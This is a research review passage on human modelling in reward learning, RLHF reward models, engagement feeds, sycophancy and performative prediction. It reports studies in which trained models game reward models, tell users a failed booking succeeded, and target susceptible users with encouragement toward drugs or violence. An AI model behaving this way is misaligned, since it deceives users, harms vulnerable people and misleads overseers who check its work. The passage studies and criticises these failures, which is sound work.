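Simulations in *Human irrationality* (2021) support the concern about wrong assumptions. Treating people as noisily rational when they had some other bias reduced the accuracy of the inferred goals far more than the biases themselves did. Some biases even made goals easier to infer, as long as the program accounted for them.

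### How much error a human model can have

In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2022) work out which errors the standard behavioural models can tolerate. If the only aim is to find the best course of action, the noisily rational model tolerates many errors, as long as in every situation the person takes each action sometimes and the best one most often. The reluctant cake eater violates this condition, because their most frequent choice is the wrong one. To rank all courses of action correctly, the noisily rational model has to be right about everything except how noisy the choices are. A model in which people always choose the best action tolerates no errors for either purpose.

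None of the standard models is robust to a mistake about the discount rate, which measures how much less people value later rewards. In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024), Skalse and Abate prove that even a tiny mistake can make the inferred reward function almost unrelated to the true one.

Suppose, for example, that someone values a reward next year at 90% of the same reward now, but the program assumes 91%. The program then calculates that gaining 91 now and losing 100 next year is worth zero, so adding this exchange to the inferred goals doesn't change the behaviour it predicts. At the person's actual discount rate, the exchange is worth 1, and an exchange a million times larger is worth a million. The program could add an enormous term of this kind without losing accuracy, but a system that used the correct discount rate would then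 pursue that term above everything else.

This is a worst case, and a program that favours simple reward functions might never add such a term. Skalse and Abate note that restricting the possible reward functions could avoid the problem, but only if the restricted set still includes the true one.

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) reach a more hopeful conclusion in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*. They also start with a worst case, for tasks with continuous actions such as steering. For any dataset and assumed model, they construct an imaginary person who behaves almost exactly as the model predicts, but the goals inferred from the data are badly wrong. This person departs from the model at precisely the recorded actions, which is unlikely to happen in reality.

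They then prove a limit on the average error under stated conditions:

Expected squared error in the reward parameters ≤ (2/c) × average divergence between the person's behaviour and the model

The divergence is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, averaged over the situations the person encounters. One condition is that a single set of reward parameters fits the data best. Another is that the logarithm of each action's probability curves downwards by at least c as the reward parameters change. Roughly, the second condition means that if someone prefers chocolate to vanilla, raising the reward for chocolate never makes them switch to vanilla. Hong and colleagues think many natural biases meet it, but they also describe a simple navigation task in which it fails.

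When the conditions hold, halving the divergence halves the limit on the squared error, which lowers the limit on the error by about 30%. But the limits can be very loose. Hong and colleagues also bound the divergence caused by a wrong discount factor. With four actions, rewards of at most 1 and discount factors of 0.8 and 0.9, their formula gives a bound of 40, whereas a model that gave all four actions equal probability would have a divergence of at most 1.39.

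Hong and colleagues' experiments are better evidence about typical errors. In simulated mazes and a moon-landing game, small errors in the human model led to small errors in the inferred goals. One experiment used recordings of ten people playing the landing game, in which the players often crashed before moving far enough sideways. Hong and colleagues trained a network to imitate these players and treated its play as the true human behaviour. As they moved the assumed model from near-perfect play towards this network's play, the estimate of where the players wanted to land improved.

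The design of this test favoured their conclusion, because the program had to infer only one number and each step moved the assumed model directly towards the truth. Real improvements to a human model usually fix only some errors, and the remaining ones may be those that matter for the goal.

The two groups' results are compatible because Hong and colleagues assume that one reward function fits best, which excludes the neutral exchanges behind Skalse and Abate's result. Skalse and Abate object that this assumption fails in most real cases. They also object to measuring error by the distance between reward functions, because two functions with tiny values can be very close and still rank every option in opposite orders. Working on a better human model is therefore reasonable when the developer can list the possible goals in advance, such as a few landing sites, but a better model is a much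 weaker safeguard when the goal could be almost anything.

### Better predictions and worse inferences

*Literal or Pedagogic Human?* (Milli and Dragan, 2019) gives a small example in which the better predictor is worse at inferring goals. In everyday terms, suppose café customers want either quiet or company, and a waiter has recorded where nine of them sat. Two models agree about the customers who want quiet but differ about those who want company.

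| | Corner | Middle | Shared table |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded customers who wanted quiet | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Recorded customers who wanted company | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| First model's prediction for those who want company | 0 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| Second model's prediction for those who want company | 0 | 2/3 | 1/3 |

The first model matches the recorded frequencies exactly, and its predictions make the recorded seats four times as likely as the second model's do. Now suppose a robot has to guess what a customer in the middle wants, starting from even odds. The first model leaves the odds even, while the second gives a two-thirds chance of company. Two of the three customers in the middle did want company, so the second model is better at inferring goals. Across all nine customers, it gives the true goals a probability of 4/27, compared with 1/8 for the first. (Milli and Dragan print 8/81 instead of 4/27,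 which would reverse the result, but their own table gives 4/27.)

The robot's even starting odds are also wrong, since six of the nine customers wanted company. With the correct odds of two to one, the first model would do as well as the second. The second model does better only because its error cancels the error in the starting odds, much as a wrong forecast made up for a short-sighted planner in Swamy and colleagues' merging experiment.

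Milli and Dragan also used data from 60 people who moved through a grid of coloured tiles, some safe and some dangerous. They tested how well simulated robots could infer from these paths which colours were safe. Some participants simply tried to earn points, while others also tried to teach a watching learner. A robot that assumed people were teaching did badly when they weren't. It did no better than a simpler robot even when people were trying to teach, although its model predicted these participants' movements better. Giving it a still more accurate model, which allowed for a mixture of teaching and ordinary play, didn't help.

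Milli and Dragan suggest training a human model directly to infer goals, which is the counterpart of decision-focused learning. They expect this to be harder than training the model to predict behaviour, and it requires records of people's true goals. The researchers had such records because they had told participants which tiles were safe, but a developer who observes ordinary behaviour does not have them.

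### How a reward model trains a chatbot

Chatbot developers face the same problem when they use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of answers, and developers train a reward model to give higher scores to the answers people prefer. The usual formula is:

Probability of preferring answer 1 = exp(r₁) / (exp(r₁) + exp(r₂))

Here r₁ and r₂ are the scores of the two answers. This is the noisily rational model again, so it has the same weakness. It can't distinguish someone who picks the more flattering answer in a hurry from someone who values flattery. This is one way a chatbot can become sycophantic, as one did in 2025.

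The developers then train the chatbot, or policy, to write answers with high scores. To keep it from changing too much, they usually subtract a penalty:

Training objective = average score − λ × divergence from the original policy

Benchmarks mostly rate reward models by pairwise accuracy, the share of pairs in which the better answer gets the higher score. *The Accuracy Paradox in RLHF* (2024) was an early report that this measure can mislead. In its experiments, the best chatbots were trained with moderately accurate reward models rather than the most accurate ones. However, the study judged the chatbots with other reward models, so it doesn't show which chatbots people would have preferred.

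*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) offers an explanation. Pairwise accuracy depends only on the order of a reward model's scores, but training also depends on how far apart they are. Suppose a policy writes good, middling and poor answers equally often and never writes gibberish.

| | True quality | Score from X | Score from Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good answer | 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
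| Middling answer | 0.5 | 0.99 | 0 |
| Poor answer | 0 | 0.98 | 0.10 |
| Gibberish | −1 | −1 | −1 |

Reward model X orders all six pairs correctly, and Y gets one pair wrong. But X gives nearly the same score to everything the policy writes. If the policy has one adjustable number per answer, the average quality of its answers at first rises 45 times as fast with Y as with X. More training wouldn't close the gap. With λ = 0.1, the best possible policy under Y raises average quality from 0.50 to almost 1. The best possible policy under X raises it only to 0.53, because larger changes would add more to the penalty than to the score.

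Razin and colleagues use "reward variance" to mean the spread of scores over the policy's own answers. They prove that the minimum time needed to improve the policy by a given amount grows at least as fast as the variance to the power of −1/3, so reducing the variance by a factor of 1,000 makes this lower bound ten times as long. For simple policies like the one in the example, they also prove that training on a perfectly accurate reward model can take arbitrarily longer than training on one that ranks almost every pair of answers wrongly. In experiments with language models of up to 8 billion parameters, training on an imperfect reward model sometimes worked better than training on the true reward.

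As with the miscalibrated car model P, a correction after training could help. Stretching X's scores for the answers that the policy writes would solve the problem in this example. In a real reward model, small differences between scores may be mostly noise, and stretching would enlarge the noise too.

The best reward model also depends on the policy. A policy that often wrote gibberish would quickly learn from X to stop. Razin and colleagues prove that the best reward model can differ between starting policies, so no ranking of reward models that ignores the policy can be right for all of them.

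### When training finds the reward model's errors

A policy learns faster when the reward model spreads its scores widely, but it can also learn the reward model's mistakes faster. In over-optimisation, also called reward hacking, the score keeps rising while the true quality of the answers falls.

The simplest way to use a reward model is best-of-N sampling, in which the policy writes N answers and the system shows the user the one with the highest score. Suppose the true quality of answers is spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the reward model ranks them perfectly except for one answer in 1,000. That answer cites an impressive but invented source and is worthless, but the reward model scores it above everything else. This reward model has a pairwise accuracy of 99.8%.

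| Number of answers to choose from | 1 | 10 | 30 | 100 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average true quality of the chosen answer | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.94 | 0.90 | 0.37 |

Choosing from more answers helps at first, because the reward model is right about nearly all of them. Beyond about 30 answers, the growing chance of including a worthless one outweighs the benefit. With 1,000 answers, the result is worse than showing one at random, even though the average score has risen at every step.

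RLHF can do more damage than best-of-N sampling because it changes which answers the policy writes. Once a few invented sources earn high scores, the policy produces more of them, and an error that was rare in the test data becomes common. Razin and colleagues warn that accuracy on a benchmark may be misleading because the benchmark's answers may differ greatly from those the policy writes. The λ penalty limits both the change in the policy and useful improvement. Developers can also collect new human comparisons as the policy changes, much as rangers learn more about poachers by recording attacks against varied patrols.

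Over-optimisation is easy to miss if the test resembles the reward model. In *When Optimization Meets Human Intent*, Yan and Cheng (2026) review research on training image generators to match people's preferences. They point out that studies often evaluate the images with automatic scores that may share the assumptions of the scores used in training. Both scores can then improve without the images getting closer to what users wanted, so the final check has to involve people.

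### Whether benchmarks predict the trained chatbot

A benchmark is useful for choosing a reward model if its scores predict how good the resulting chatbot will be. RewardBench, the first widely used benchmark, became less useful as reward models improved. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) reports that among the top models, higher RewardBench scores correlated with worse results after RLHF. Papers on newer benchmarks therefore compare scores with the behaviour of the trained chatbots. *RM-Bench* (2024), for example, tests whether reward models that put substance above style produce chatbots that rely less on style.

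*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) is a harder version of the RewardBench benchmark, with 1,865 prompts, about 70% of them unpublished requests from real users. In most of its six categories, the reward model has to pick the one correct answer out of four. A model that ranked the correct answer above each wrong one 90% of the time, independently, would succeed on only 73% of such prompts. Leading reward models scored about 20 points lower than on the original RewardBench.

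Malik and colleagues tested how well a reward model's benchmark score predicts its performance in best-of-N sampling and in RLHF. They found a strong correlation with best-of-N results, but describe the scores only as a helpful signal for RLHF. The difference makes sense, because best-of-N sampling is almost the same task as the benchmark and leaves the policy unchanged. RLHF resembles a closed-loop driving test because the reward model's scores affect the answers it has to judge next.

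They also found that a reward model should come from the same family of language models as the policy it trains. Otherwise the resulting chatbot can be much worse, even if the reward model has a higher benchmark score. This fits Razin and colleagues' theorem that different policies need different reward models, although the experiment doesn't establish that reward variance is the cause.

A model with a higher average score can also be worse for a particular use. The top reward model on *RewardBench 2* averaged 84.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 79.5, but in mathematics Gemini scored 89.8 and the top model scored 77.6. The developer of a mathematics tutor would have good reason to prefer Gemini. For best-of-N sampling, the score in the relevant category may be enough to choose a model. For RLHF, the benchmark can narrow the list, but the developer should then train a small policy from the intended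 model family with each remaining candidate and have people compare the results.

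## Deployed systems that model their users

Social media feeds and chatbots record far more behaviour than a robot or a health programme can, so the companies that run them can often predict what a user will watch or approve of. They use these predictions to increase something they can measure, such as time on the site or the share of thumbs-up ratings. If that measure differs from what is good for users, a more accurate model of their behaviour can do more harm.

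### Feeds that maximise engagement

A recommender system chooses which posts or videos each person sees. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) reports that in April 2023, Twitter's system ranked tweets by predicting ten kinds of engagement, such as replying to a tweet or lingering on it for two minutes.

Ranking by engagement assumes that people engage with what they want to see. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, show how this can fail even if a platform cares only about its users. In their model, a user has a thoughtful side, whose preferences count as the real ones, and an impulsive side. The thoughtful side decides whether to open the app, and after each item it still wants more with probability q. But with probability p, an item hooks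 the impulsive side, and the user moves on to the next one without considering whether to stop. They call p the content's "moreishness". An item is worth v on average while the thoughtful side wants more and nothing afterwards, and the time it takes is always worth W elsewhere. If the user opens the app:

Expected items viewed = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

Expected benefit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

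The first term in each formula covers the part of the session that the user wants, and the second covers the part after they would rather leave. If the expected benefit is negative, the user stays away. The table uses v = 2 and W = 1.

| | q | p | Items viewed | Benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original content | 0.80 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Better content | 0.90 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Moreish content | 0.80 | 0.75 | 8 | 2 |
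| The most moreish content the user will accept | 0.80 | 0.83 | 10 | 0 |

Better content and the most moreish content both double the length of a session, but better content doubles the user's benefit while the most moreish content removes it. A platform that predicted session length perfectly could not tell them apart. Training on decisions would not help if the decision loss counted only time on the site. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when only moreishness varies, the content that keeps people longest always leaves them with no benefit. Any further increase in moreishness makes them quit altogether, so engagement rises steadily and then collapses.

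Moreish content isn't always bad, because it may also be more enjoyable. If v rose by the same amount as p, the user's benefit would rise from 5 to about 6.5, with sessions of about six items, and then fall, reaching 0 only when sessions reached their maximum of about 14.5 items. The model shows that engagement can mislead a well-meaning platform, but it doesn't measure how often this happens.

Milli and colleagues looked for this mismatch on Twitter in February 2023. For each of 806 American users, they collected the first ten tweets the engagement ranking would have shown and the ten newest tweets from accounts the user followed. The users then rated both sets in a random order. The table gives the difference between the two sets in standard deviations.

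| | Engagement ranking compared with newest first |
|---|---|
| User wants to see such tweets, all tweets | +0.06 |
| User wants to see such tweets, political tweets | −0.18 |
| Anger expressed, all tweets | +0.47 |
| Anger expressed, political tweets | +0.75 |
| Hostility to the other political side | +0.24 |
| Reader's opinion of the other side after reading | −0.17 |

Users slightly preferred the engagement ranking overall, so the audit does not show that it made the feed worse in general. However, users wanted the political tweets it chose less than the newest political tweets. Twitter's own experiments had found that people spent more time on the site with the engagement ranking, which would have hidden this problem. The lasting effect on users is less clear. Milli and colleagues cite a study of Facebook and Instagram that found that the ranking had no significant effect on hostility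 between political groups over periods of up to three months.

### Assistants that learn from approval

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT. The update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and changed how the model used memory and recent data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively.

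Before the launch, OpenAI's automated tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy and trusted the users' reaction over the experts' doubts. It finished releasing the update on 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing it three days later. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI admitted that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". Its account is good evidence that approval signals contributed to the problem, but it doesn't separate their effect from the effects of the update's other changes.

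People can prefer an AI that benefits them less. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) had 800 people discuss a real conflict from their past with either a sycophantic or a non-sycophantic AI. Those who used the sycophantic one felt 25% more in the right and were 10% less willing to repair the relationship, for example by apologising. They also rated its answers 9% higher, trusted it more and were more willing to use it again. A reward model that predicted these ratings perfectly would therefore favour the sycophantic AI.

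Some of these participants may have been in the right, but the effects were larger in a second experiment, which used written conflicts where online readers had agreed the person was in the wrong. Both experiments measured what people intended to do, not what they did.

Training on approval can also teach an assistant to treat some users worse than others. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained a small language model on ratings from simulated users. When a booking tool failed, the model learned to tell users that the booking had succeeded. In therapy-like conversations, it learned to encourage users who wanted to take drugs or commit violence. Even when only 2% of users rewarded such encouragement, the model learned to recognise those users from their background and encourage them, while giving everyone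 else appropriate advice.

A better model of users can make this worse. Suppose susceptible users rate encouragement +1 and caution −1, and everyone else does the reverse. If 2% are susceptible and the assistant can't tell who they are, it gets its highest average rating, 0.96, by advising caution to everyone. Encouraging a user would get a higher expected rating only if the assistant's model put that user's chance of being susceptible above 50%, so a crude user model does no harm. An assistant that could identify every susceptible user would encourage all of them and raise its average rating to 1.00, which would look like a small improvement to a developer who watched only the average.

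The remedies that Williams and colleagues tried often failed. Adding safety examples to the training data barely reduced the harmful behaviour in therapy-like conversations, but it improved the model's scores on standard safety tests. When they used another language model to remove harmful conversations from the training data, the assistant stopped lying about bookings but learned to talk users out of booking.

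No real users took part, and the researchers describe some of their simulated feedback as unrealistic. They cite concurrent work by Wen and colleagues (2024), in which training on feedback from real people taught models to mislead those people about factual and programming questions. The mechanism is therefore plausible outside simulations, but how often it occurs in deployed assistants is unknown.

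Ordinary human feedback may favour agreement only weakly. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) examined three datasets of people's choices between answers. People chose the more agreeable answer more often, by margins of 10.6, 8.6 and 1.5 percentage points. Many of these choices were reasonable, because the user's claim was valid. When users made invalid claims about morality or relationships, the margin was 23.4 points in favour of agreement in one dataset and 2.3 points against it in another. The pressure towards sycophancy therefore seems to depend on who gives the feedback and what the developer asks them to judge. The study didn't train models on these datasets, so it can't show how far training would amplify a small preference.

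### Memory, profiles and agreement

Many assistants now store past conversations or a short profile of each user. Jain, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, tested the effect of this stored context using two weeks of real conversations from 38 people. When models gave personal advice, a profile drawn from these conversations increased excessive agreement by 45% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 33% for Claude Sonnet 4 and 16% for GPT 4.1 Mini. It made no significant difference for Llama 4 Scout or GPT 5.1.

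Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested 14 models with invented users. A one-paragraph profile placed just before the question raised the rate of inappropriate agreement by an average of 7.0 percentage points. The rate rose for every model, with increases ranging from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. The average effect was smaller when a long conversation separated the profile from the question.

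It is unclear whether the models were adapting to the particular user. A profile of the wrong person had little effect in Bhattacharjee and colleagues' tests, which suggests they were. But *Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models* (2026) classes only 5.5% of cases as specific to a profile, meaning at most a quarter of the profiles tried made the model sycophantic on the same question. In 57.8% of cases, at least three-quarters of the profiles had this effect. The studies may disagree because Bhattacharjee and colleagues wrote each question for a particular invented user, so the wrong profile did not fit the question.

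Jain and colleagues found that accuracy mattered more clearly when models explained political topics. The explanations moved towards a user's views only when the model could correctly infer those views from past conversations. Some users may want this, but a more accurate user model can also make an assistant more one-sided.

Unlike these studies, which measured what models wrote, *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) measured effects on people, in a randomised trial at Google DeepMind. Over five days, 992 people discussed relationships with a chatbot that had no information about them, a memory of their earlier conversations or a summary of a long survey they had completed. People noticed the personalisation, but neither kind made them feel closer to the chatbot, regret sharing information or accept more impossible suggestions from it. Closeness and perceived usefulness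 rose in all three groups, so repeated use seems to have mattered more than personalisation.

There were some exceptions. The rate at which people shared personal details grew faster with the chatbot that had a memory, although they didn't report being more open. After the study, people in the survey group were more comfortable asking human experts for advice than people whose chatbot knew nothing about them. Akbulut and colleagues designed the trial to detect differences of about 0.3 standard deviations, so it could easily have missed smaller effects. Five days may also be too short for some effects to appear.

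### Whether knowing the user makes an AI more persuasive

The largest study of personalised persuasion found only a small effect. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) ran experiments with 76,977 British adults, most of whom discussed a political issue with one of 19 language models. Personalising the arguments, for example by giving the model the person's initial opinion and reasons, moved opinions by an extra 0.43 percentage points on average, and no method added more than 1 point. Telling the model to use facts and evidence worked better, moving opinions by 10.6 points compared with 8.3 for a basic instruction to be persuasive.

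In some models, predicting how people in general would respond also increased persuasion more than personalisation did. Hackenburg and colleagues trained a reward model to predict how much each reply would change someone's opinion. Using it to choose the highest-scoring of at least 12 possible replies at each turn made open-source models 2.3 points more persuasive and commercial ones about 0.6 points more persuasive. The methods that made the models more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate.

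*Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026) found a much larger effect of personalisation in an experiment where an AI tried to change participants' rankings of a set of options. When the AI used their personal context, 59.2% reconsidered their ranking, compared with 35.0% when it did not. Participants whose context was used felt more influenced, but they did not trust the AI more or consider it more competent. The effect may be larger here because personal facts are more relevant to people's own choices than to political questions.

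Results may also depend on which outcome is measured. In *Personalized to Persuade* (2026), 407 people heard an assistant argue against an expert's recommendation in a fictional scenario. The cues that changed how persuasive the assistant was did not detectably change how much people relied on it. The evidence doesn't support a general claim that personal information makes AI much more persuasive, but it doesn't rule out large effects on particular decisions.

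### Predictions that change what they predict

A feed or an assistant can also change the behaviour it predicts. Perdomo and colleagues formalized this effect, called performative prediction, in 2020. A model's performative risk is its average prediction error on the outcomes that occur when someone uses it. *Machine Learning as Performative Materialist Practice* (2026) explains that a model is performatively stable when its predictions match the outcomes that result from acting on them.

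A model can become more accurate by making people easier to predict. Suppose a viewer would choose comedies half the time and documentaries half the time. The best forecast for each choice is 50%, with an expected squared error of 0.25. If the platform forecasts a 90% chance of a comedy and fills the feed with comedies until the viewer picks them 90% of the time, the error falls to 0.09. The new forecast is calibrated, and retraining on the new data would produce the same forecast, but the viewer now chooses documentaries 10% of the time instead of 50%.

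In the extreme case, a forecast always causes the outcome to occur with the predicted probability. Every forecast is then calibrated, but error is zero for forecasts of 0% and 100% and largest for a forecast of 50%. Accuracy can't be used to choose between 0% and 100%, even if one outcome would be far better for the person. More generally, *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) proves that a model can be calibrated to the outcomes it causes, for every group of people, and still have the highest possible performative risk.

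*When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) examines the medical version of this problem. Suppose a hospital treats 100 patients with fast-growing tumours, of whom 40% survive, and 100 with slow-growing tumours, of whom 70% survive. A model forecasts both rates exactly. The hospital then stops treating patients whose forecast survival is below 50%, believing treatment would help them little, and survival among patients with fast-growing tumours falls to 20%.

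| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths among 200 patients | 90 | 110 |
| Area under the ROC curve (higher is better) | 0.65 | 0.75 |
| Mean squared error of the original forecasts | 0.225 | 0.205 |

The decision leads to 20 more deaths, yet both accuracy scores improve. Retraining would lower the forecast for fast-growing tumours to 20% and make the hospital's policy look even more reasonable.

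A helpful model can look less accurate when people act on its forecasts. If a clinic phones patients who are forecast to have a 30% chance of missing an appointment, and only 15% then miss it, the forecasts look too high because the calls worked. *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions* (2022) treats using a model as an intervention with its own causal effect. A hospital could measure that effect with a randomised trial in which only some doctors see the forecasts.

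### Changing the goal, limiting influence or modelling people less

The most direct remedy is to replace engagement and approval with a decision loss based on what users want after reflection. Milli and colleagues tested a simple version, selecting the ten tweets each person most wanted to see from the roughly 20 they had rated. This feed contained less anger and hostility than the engagement ranking, mainly because it removed tweets from the other political side and attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side remained about as common. Breaking ties in favour of less hostile tweets avoided much of this problem, but it required the researchers to choose a social goal on users' behalf.

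Considered interests are hard to measure too. Platforms rarely have survey answers about what users want, and Cheng and colleagues' participants showed that an immediate rating can be as misleading as a click. Kleinberg and colleagues suggest that even a little extra data could help a platform distinguish valuable content from moreish content. Asking people days later whether they were glad of the advice or the time spent would probably be better still. But few people would answer, so developers would have to train a model to predict the answers, which would bring back the risk of over-optimisation.

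Developers could instead limit how much a system influences its users. But useful advice is supposed to influence people, so a limit needs a baseline of what they would have done or wanted without that influence. Even the newest-first feed in Milli and colleagues' audit was not a neutral baseline, because Twitter's ranking had already affected which accounts people followed. Williams and colleagues doubt that any existing proposal of this kind prevents harm without unrealistic assumptions.

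Narrower limits are easier to apply. Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest withholding a user's profile, or summarising it differently, when a question calls for factual correction. This seems sensible, but the assistant would have to recognise such questions. Even without a profile, models' rates of inappropriate agreement ranged from 0.2% to 47.9%, so this approach would leave most of the problem in place for some of them.

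In *Thoughts on Human Models*, Kumar and Garrabrant propose more research into powerful AI systems that don't model people. Their main argument is that people can check such a system's work more reliably. Suppose 10% of the transport plans a system might produce are good, and all of these look good to inspectors. If 5% of the bad plans also look good, a plan that passes inspection is good 69% of the time. If the system has learned what impresses inspectors, so that half of the bad plans look good, the figure falls to 18%. They also argue that a small design fault is enough to make a system with an accurate model of people start manipulating them.

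Kumar and Garrabrant acknowledge serious difficulties. Human preferences are a major source of information about what a system should do, and even planning a transport network requires some knowledge of how people behave. Systems that model people may also perform better, which gives companies a reason to build them. In a debate with Garrabrant that Bensinger published, Rohin Shah of DeepMind expected Garrabrant to concede that these incentives are hard to overcome but to reply that any plan will involve some hard step.

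The proposal is also difficult to apply to language models, which learn about people from the text they train on. Hackenburg and colleagues' results suggest that deleting personal data would do little to make such models less persuasive. The proposal is more practical for systems that work on problems such as theorem proving, although someone must still decide how to use the results. Kumar and Garrabrant conclude that developers should model people either very well or not at all. For an assistant, "very well" has to mean capturing what people want, because predicting their ratings more accurately can make it easier to exploit them.
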